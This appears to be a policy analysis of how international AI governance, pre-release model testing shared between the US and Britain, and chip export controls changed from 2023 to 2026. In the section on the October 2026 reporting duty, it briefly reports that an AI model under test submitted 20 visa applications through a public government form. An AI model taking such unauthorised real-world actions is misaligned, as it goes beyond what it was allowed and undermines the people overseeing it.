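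The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, Reuters reported. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". His office also said it could not agree with every part of the text. The government complained in particular that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

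Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American reasons. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) quotes the line that most commentators remembered, in which Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" as no way to win in AI. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), he also argued that restricting AI now would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations, and called for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. He criticized the EU's laws on privacy and online platforms by name, and warned against "ideological bias" in AI.

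Safety was probably not the main obstacle to an American signature, because the statement contained so little about it. But the signatories endorsed several things the new administration opposed, including gender equality, sustainability and a planned UN dialogue on AI governance. Information integrity was also contentious. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the administration has since recommended deleting references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk.

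Britain and the United States seem to have rejected the same text for different reasons. British officials wanted more on national security, and Vance wanted fewer constraints on companies. Britain's government had also changed from Conservative to Labour since Bletchley. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change suited Washington, but it does not prove that Britain refused to sign to please Trump.

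Other delegations stayed when the Americans walked out but did not defend the Seoul agenda. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was "a time for innovation and acceleration". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, came closest to contradicting Vance when he asked for "governance and standards" to manage risks and uphold shared values.

### An American signature in New Delhi

A year after Paris, the United States signed the declaration at India's summit in February 2026. The summit was the largest so far, and *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described it as being as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and told the other governments on February 20, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

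Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI policy has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the change in the summits' themes from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic, and complained that UN discussions still had an "atmosphere of fear". He offered American technology instead, through a new export program.

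The next day the organizers released a declaration that both the United States and China had endorsed. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed it, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written three weeks later, put the number at 91. In *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, the endorsers mostly "take note" of or "recognize" projects, including a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI and a playbook on training workers. Critics quoted by Dawn called the text too generic to protect the public.

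Brookings considers the US endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris, and suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That may be right, but the declaration is weak evidence for it because it required almost nothing of the United States. Partners have little reason to doubt such a promise, since a later president would have little to reverse.

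### What changed in the wording

The table compares how often a few words appear in the four leading texts. It leaves out headings and lists of signatories, and counts "risks" and "risk-based" as "risk".

| Text | Did the US sign? | "safety" | "risk" | "governance" | "voluntary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | 12 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Yes | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
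| Paris statement, 2025 | No | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Seoul text is only about 60 percent as long as the Bletchley text, so "safety" appears at roughly the same rate in both. The rate starts to fall with the Paris text, which uses the word four times, including once in the name of the Bletchley summit.

At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is similar enough that the second sentence may be an edit of the first, with "risks" changed to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "important". Similarly, the Paris signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", while the New Delhi signatories left out "safe" and wanted it to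 be "secure, trustworthy and robust".

Diplomats argue over single words, so the order in which "safety" and "governance" disappeared from the summit texts is informative. Word counts are still a crude measure, since a government can repeat "safety" without committing itself to anything. "Safety" was already scarce in the Paris text, which Washington refused to sign. "Governance" was still common there and vanished only from the New Delhi text, which Washington signed a day after Kratsios had rejected the idea. It looks as though other governments lost interest in safety partly for their own reasons. The Indian hosts may then have removed "governance" to secure an American signature, but this is a guess. India also wanted as many endorsers as it could get, and a text that offended nobody served that purpose whatever Washington thought.

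### Who moved the agenda

If France, India and others were already shifting their focus from AI safety to investment before Trump returned to office, their conduct at the Paris summit is weak evidence of how they judged American promises. Most of the evidence for this earlier shift concerns France.

Kraus traces France's shift away from AI regulation to 2023. That year France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models, about 18 months after it had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover them. In between, ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment and the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, a former minister and one of Mistral's founders, warned that the costs of complying with the act "could kill Mistral". The shift came a year before the 2024 American election and had nothing to do with it.

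The plans for the French summit also predated Vance's speech. The leaders in Seoul were already calling it the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, without the word "safety" that Britain had used in the name of its summit. A joint declaration with Canada, which the Government of Canada published before the summit, described AI that would benefit "individuals and the planet" and reduce inequality, in language similar to the later Paris statement. A background note from the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, emphasized attracting investment and building European champions. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the member states had approved the Paris statement by the evening of February 6, four days before the summit opened. Vance's speech therefore cannot have changed the text, though the drafters could have anticipated American objections.

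The first argument for American influence is that much of the earlier safety agenda was itself American. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers that covered testing models for biological threats and for the ability to replicate themselves. Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to the White House. Once the US government stopped supplying drafts, the agenda would have weakened even if nobody else had changed their mind.

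Other governments also had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. In February 2025 Trump ordered plans for tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital rules or taxes hurt American companies, and his administration later lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Kraus thinks leaders who wanted to calm relations with the United States became more hesitant to press for AI policies the administration disliked.

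The clearest sign of American influence is the Statement on AI for Prosperity, which G7 leaders issued in Canada in June 2025. It never uses the word "safety", and most of it concerns helping businesses adopt AI. The leaders expressed concern about the strain on power grids and about people missing out on the technology, but did not mention AI-assisted fraud or biological threats. The G7's 2018 statement on AI, also issued while Trump was president, was optimistic too but still encouraged industry to address safety, so enthusiasm alone does not explain the omission.

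That is better evidence of what Washington would accept than of what the other six members believed. All seven have to agree on a joint statement, so one unwilling member can keep a word out. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes France and the EU at the Paris summit as moving toward investment to compete with the United States and China. A government with that motive may not have fought hard for the word.

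On balance, the turn toward investment began in Europe before the American election, and the change of president then made it faster and more complete. The earlier European shift explains most of the Paris statement. American pressure better explains the G7 statement of 2025 and perhaps the absence of the word "governance" in New Delhi. Neither explanation fits India neatly, because Modi was still asking for standards in Paris, and poorer countries hoped to share in the benefits of AI for reasons unrelated to Trump.

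### What companies did with their Seoul pledges

Companies made the most exact promises at the summits. In Seoul, 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

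The first part is easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that tests AI models, shows that only three developers had such policies in August 2024. The December 2025 edition lists 12. Ten of them are among the original 16, and the other two are the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Magic.

| Original signatories | On METR's list in December 2025 | Not on the list |
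|---|---|---|
| American (9) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Other (7) | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Seven of the nine American companies had published a policy, compared with three of the seven others, even though it was the American government that had turned against the safety agenda. The list dates from ten months after the deadline, so some of the ten may have published late. Interest in the pledges also continued after Biden's term. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that Britain added more organizations on February 7, 2025, although they may have decided to join before Trump took office.

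The companies' voluntary promise thus lasted better than the governments' plan to agree on thresholds, but the companies had other reasons to keep it. METR's later edition refers to a European code of practice for general-purpose models and to a California law, Senate Bill 53, which both bear on the same kind of safety policy. A company that sells in Europe or builds models in California would have wanted such a policy anyway, so the pledges might have fared worse without these rules.

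Publishing a policy also doesn't ensure that a company follows it. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the pledge lets it change its approach if it publicly explains why. The companies promised to take advice on thresholds from their home governments where appropriate, and to share with those governments or other trusted bodies any details too sensitive to publish. If a government stops asking, that check weakens even if every company keeps its pledge.

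Perrigo reports that companies at the New Delhi summit made new commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve its performance in neglected languages. Those commitments included no overt mention of the earlier efforts to coordinate on risk.

### From Evian to the Paris Call

Controls on the most capable models returned to the agenda in June 2026, when G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Executives of the leading AI companies joined them for a formal session, which *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) calls only the second such meeting with business in the group's history. According to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), they agreed that the West should work together to rein in the most capable models and keep China at bay. Washington had just alarmed its allies by suspending access to Anthropic's latest models.

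Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the compromise as a formula of "trusted partners", under which selected states and companies would get access to advanced American models if they accepted conditions of use that satisfied the United States. Governments at Bletchley had planned to share test results with countries where a model was in use. Allies had more at stake at Evian because the talks were about which countries would get the model, and Washington kept the power to decide.

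Nobody had consulted the countries left out of the group about trusted partners, and China made them another offer. It presented itself as a supporter of UN leadership on AI and promised developing countries technology and training, The Next Web (2026) reported on the last day of the G7 meeting.

The split was clear at the UN General Assembly in September. Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*), while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for it. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) described China as not opposed to oversight within the UN. Because American opposition makes an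 agreement unlikely, China gives up nothing by taking this position, and its statements are no more reliable a guide to its future conduct than Biden's were to America's.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to let outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

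France might well have sponsored something like the Call whoever was president in Washington. It had hosted the 2025 summit and the Evian meeting, and more capable models gave every government a reason to return to safety. But the list of signatories makes the Call look like hedging. Six governments obtained from American companies, without the American government, a version of what Washington had offered them at Bletchley. If the companies keep their word, these governments will hear of serious incidents even under a president who has no interest in telling them. The hedge is weak because the companies remain subject to American law, and a government that can suspend access to a model can probably also stop a company from giving it to foreign testers.

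Two weeks later, on November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is harder to read as a response to American unreliability. UN members had agreed in September 2024, while Biden was president, to start a global dialogue on AI governance and create a scientific panel, and the signatories in Paris reaffirmed both. Guterres would probably have made a similar appeal anyway. The one-year deadline is new, but the speed of AI development could explain it as easily as Trump's hostility.

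Money spent on alternatives to American technology would be stronger evidence of hedging. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) reports that allies fear an American "kill switch" on the AI systems they use and that many want more control over their own. But Scott and Pan judged that, as of early 2026, a shift by governments from American to local suppliers was still "more a risk than a reality".

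## Safety testing shared with allies

The United States and Britain carried out the kind of pre-release testing that governments had planned at Bletchley, and their joint work continued after the change of president in January 2025. In September 2026, the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. Less than three weeks later, a British newspaper reported that the White House had reversed its position.

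### What Biden's order required of developers

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the secretary of commerce to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security. A company had to report what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

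NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with fast internal connections that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Officials could therefore have learned from the reports who was able to train a covered model within two weeks.

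The order relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, so companies had a legal duty to report. They did not have to let the government test a model, or to wait for its approval before releasing one. Foreign governments gained no right to see the reports. This part of the order treated foreigners as a risk, and directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

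In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent, but had not finished it when Biden left office. A completed regulation would have taken longer to repeal than the order did.

### An institute, a memorandum and a network

Biden's order gave the testing work to NIST. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry it out. Britain was founding its own institute at about that time. Congress passed no law creating the American institute, so it depended on the department's existing powers and budget.

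On April 1, 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. The institutes were to develop common testing methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and look into exchanging staff. Governments normally choose such a memorandum when they do not want to create legal duties.

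The memorandum did not require companies to give testers access to their models, and at the end of that month most of the major developers still had not done so. In August 2024 the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with the British institute on its feedback to the companies. The two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. American support probably helped the British testers, though the companies may have been ready to give them access by then anyway.

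The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had endorsed in Seoul, first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its ten members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. They agreed to work on common testing methods, but none promised the others access to its own companies' models.

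Other British and American plans were already failing. Biden and the British prime minister had announced the Atlantic Declaration, an economic and technology partnership, in 2023. In *When Trust Becomes Strategy* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Lawrence Pixa, a retired American diplomat who then advised the British Embassy in Washington on science and technology, recalls setting clear commitments and delivery dates under the declaration. He writes that those plans "unraveled within weeks" of the 2024 election, while Biden was still president. Pixa regards both the declaration and its 2025 successor, the Technology Prosperity Deal, as statements of shared intent, and partly blames the failure on the State Department having too few staff to deliver what it signed.

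This is one participant's account and isn't specifically about AI testing, but it shows that a partner can lose the benefit of a promise before a new president takes office, even if no one revokes it. The joint test of o1 appeared during the same weeks, so testing, which needed only two small institutes and a willing company, held up better than some of the other cooperation.

### What stopped in January 2025 and what got a new name

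Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the 78 items it rescinded. Congress received formal notice of the revocation eight weeks later, because Biden's order had also amended a declaration of national emergency on cyberattacks.

The US AI Safety Institute was not on the list. Its director left in February 2025, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons, evaluate foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation of American technology that the Commerce Department considered unnecessary.

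| Part of the Biden-era arrangement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Companies' duty to report training and test results | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Government testing body inside NIST | Continued as CAISI, with a narrower mission |
| Voluntary testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Continued under CAISI |
| Joint work with Britain | Continued, including the study of Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
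| International network | Continued, but dropped "safety institutes" from its name in December 2025 |

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The new name describes a technical group, and the Trump administration could belong to one more comfortably than to a safety body.

The compulsory part of the American system therefore ended and the voluntary parts survived, even though a statutory duty seems more secure than an arrangement between two agencies. Trump had campaigned against the duty to report, which burdened companies. Testing survived because it was cheap, the companies agreed to it, and the new administration could use it to help measure Chinese models. Britain had also just renamed its own institute to stress security, which left the two governments with less to disagree about.

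### Washington returns to reviewing frontier models

The debut of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the administration's view of how much the government needed to know about AI. CIO Dive called the resulting executive order "a striking about-face".

According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), a draft of the order reportedly asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew the draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. PBS reported that he also canceled a signing event with technology executives. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

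*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The order rules that out, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory license or approval before release.

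The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, which Trump had revoked 16 months earlier. But Biden's order compelled companies to report the results of their own tests, while Trump's invites them to let the government test their models. Officials therefore learn more about a model under Trump's order if the company cooperates, but nothing if it does not. Trump's order is also narrower, covering only hacking.

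The June order does not mention allied governments. A body like the British institute could at best be one of the "other trusted partners" in line behind the American government. The NSA decides which models the order covers, and NIST, which houses the British institute's usual partner, has only a consulting role.

An ally that has to wait for an American review to finish can lose most of its testing time. Suppose a company finishes a model 40 days before launch. The British and American governments would each have 40 days if they started testing at once, but the British would have only ten if the American review came first and took the full 30 days. They would nominally have the same access, but might not have time to find a flaw and see the company fix it.

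### The September request

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico in tracing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to an unnamed senior official. "They're American companies", the official said, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

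Little of this is on the record. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources only as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House did not respond to Reuters or Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The firmest evidence comes from Anthropic, which did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access. Anthropic did not say publicly that it withheld the model because of the request, but its statement shows that Washington had a say in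 who received it.

The official's claim that this was an established policy is only partly convincing. In its favor, Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the request became public. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the British institute had typically tested models before public release, and that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit one. If Washington had always insisted on testing first, it had either finished in time for the British to test before release or not enforced the rule against them.

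The stated reason makes sense for a model with a limited release. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and officials would want to fix those flaws before anyone else could use the model to find them. The reason makes much less sense for a model about to go on sale to the public, because keeping Opus 5.5 from a friendly government's testers does little to protect American systems if hackers can use it on launch day. The request may have had other purposes, such as establishing that Washington decides who sees American models first, but the officials quoted did not say so.

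A request also has no legal force. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but Politico, Reuters and Bloomberg describe something short of an order. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had good reason to treat a request as more than advice.

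### How Britain got its access back

Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations on September 22, two days before Politico's report. Britain did not retaliate in public. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to Butcher's summary, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI.

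The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the news to the Telegraph alone. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal therefore had even less public corroboration than the request, which a British official had confirmed to another news organization.

Lobbying is one explanation for the change. Another is that the Americans had finished testing the models, since Politico described the request as lasting only until they had. That would not explain the Telegraph's wording, which was that companies may now share models with Britain before release without getting into trouble with the administration. A third possibility is that the White House, under pressure over AI safety, no longer wanted to be seen obstructing safety tests. It is unclear from the reports which mattered most. If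 it was lobbying, Britain's access depended on having a minister whom American officials would listen to, and few of the network's other members could count on that.

Narayan was also to announce amendments to a British cybersecurity bill in a speech on October 12. The amendments would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own departments, and Burnham had promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue common international safety standards. These plans might make Britain safer, but they did nothing to secure its testers' access to American models.

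### A voluntary accord and a duty to report

During the same weeks, the administration asked companies to do more on safety. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and a board committee to review reports on those controls.

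The companies also agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to try to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it had no announced means of enforcement, and he still opposed federal legislation. The reported terms gave foreign governments no part in the audits.

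Ten days later, on October 9, the administration went further when the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios, reports that the task force called disclosing and fixing incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

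The legal basis of the October statement is unclear. Biden's reporting rule cited a statute, specified the information required and set numerical thresholds. The October statement used stronger language than the June order, but news reports of it mention no law that a company would break by staying silent. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the White House said the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it formally adopted its charter on October 15. One of the task force's leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, was to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

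According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. In November the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, weeks before the American law on sharing cyberattack information was due to expire, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Britain was pursuing much the same aim by amending a bill.

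These steps suggest that Trump's return did not simply end American interest in safety. Within 21 months, his administration abolished a reporting duty, invited companies to submit models for review, and then announced a reporting duty of its own. But greater concern about safety does not necessarily make a government a better partner, because a White House that sees frontier models as dangerous has more reason both to test them and to keep them from foreigners. The same official can be involved in both. The request to withhold models from Britain reportedly came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who is also to help run the task force's working group on the accord.

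### What Britain could rely on

British testers could examine an American model before release only if the company consented and, in practice, the White House did not object. They never had a legal right to do so.

| Date | Companies' consent | Position of the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2024 | Three of the four major developers had not given the access Britain needed | Supportive, with a memorandum signed that month |
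| Late 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic allowed joint tests before release | Supportive |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | Leading companies generally allowed tests | Tolerant, with the United States entitled to go first under the June 2026 order if a company agreed |
| Late September 2026 | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI did not comment | Asked companies to wait, according to unnamed officials |
| From October 11, 2026 | Companies free to share models again | Tolerant again, according to the Telegraph |

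In April 2024 Washington supported Britain's testing of AI models, but most companies had not agreed to it. The companies Britain dealt with in September 2026 had let it test their models for almost two years, until Washington objected. At least in Anthropic's case, that objection seems to have outweighed the company's willingness to allow testing. A similar objection could prevent the outside testing that companies promised in the Paris Call.

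The suspension was short, but unlike membership of the Paris climate agreement, access to a model before its release cannot be restored afterward. If the request covered the three models launched on September 22, the British institute had already lost its chance to test them before release when the public learned of the suspension. Britain had no notice period in which to make other arrangements, but it still had its own testers and did not depend on American results, so it could resume testing as soon as the companies allowed it.

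Access is also most likely to fail when it is most valuable. Washington objected because the new models were good at hacking, the ability British testers most wanted to examine. Suppose American companies release six major models in a year, and Britain values testing the most dangerous one at 5 units and testing each of the others at 1. If the test it loses is always that of the most dangerous model, Britain loses half the value of its access, even though it loses only one test in six.

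Britain could try to secure a right to test models instead of relying on tolerance, for example by requiring tests before a model can be sold in Britain. That would give it some leverage over models that companies want to sell there, but not over one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organizations.

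## Access to American chips and models

British testers need a new model for a few weeks before its release, but most governments want a lasting supply of American chips for their data centers and models that their companies and agencies can use every day. Washington attaches conditions to that supply, such as protecting the technology from theft, keeping it from China and adopting American technical standards, which makes access one of its main tools for spreading AI security rules abroad. But a partner often has to spend money first, for instance to replace Chinese equipment. If meeting the conditions costs 25 units and access is worth 10 a year, the partner needs two and a half years of access to break even.

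### Country tiers that Washington never enforced

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Companies had until May 15 to comply. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over other governments. The rule measured chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI processor made by the American company Nvidia.

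| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced chips | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners, including Britain, Canada and Japan | Almost none | No need |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | 50,000 H100-equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027 | An agreement with Washington doubled the cap; data center operators could exceed it by meeting security and reporting rules |
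| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia | Existing ban continued | No route |

Companies in the middle group of countries could also each import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. The Carnegie Endowment thought this was too generous because a buyer could set up shell companies. Thirty shell companies could have imported 51,000 in a year, slightly more than one country's three-year cap.

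The rule also limited where the large American cloud companies could build. A company with trusted status had to keep most of its advanced chips in the United States, and could place no more than 25 percent in the middle group of countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. A company with a million chips could have put at most 70,000 in India. The weights of models trained on the largest clusters could go only to organizations based in the favored countries, under strict cybersecurity standards.

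A middle-group government could qualify for more chips by accepting American security conditions, but the rule included no way to join the favored group. India and Israel complained about their exclusion. The European Commission objected because the rule favored some EU members and capped others.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as under a non-enforcement policy. Tech Policy Press says the same of the rule's licensing category for model weights. A later administration might therefore be able to revive parts of the rule faster than it could write a new one.

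Most middle-group governments had reason to welcome this reversal, but it also rewarded those that had done nothing. A government that had hurried to sign an agreement in February to double its cap would have made concessions for something that everyone else got in May without making any. The next time Washington offers access in return for security conditions, a prudent government may wait to see whether the conditions last.

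Bilateral deals replaced the tiers. During Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf that same week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus. The press reported that the deal could include up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times the number the cap had allowed over three years. Delivery was slower. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors for the Emirati company G42 and the same number for a Saudi company. The Carnegie Endowment had warned of such delays before the repeal, noting that Biden's officials had needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42.

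### Chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to meet the American export limits of 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a license indefinitely to sell the chip there, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses after all. Trump said in August that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

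In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing case-by-case approval.

Beijing was slow to take up either offer. Two weeks after the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Customs officers reportedly turned H200s away in January 2026, but Beijing had reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies by the end of the month.

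The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026. Its controls on shipments to China had not stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A rule in force from November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

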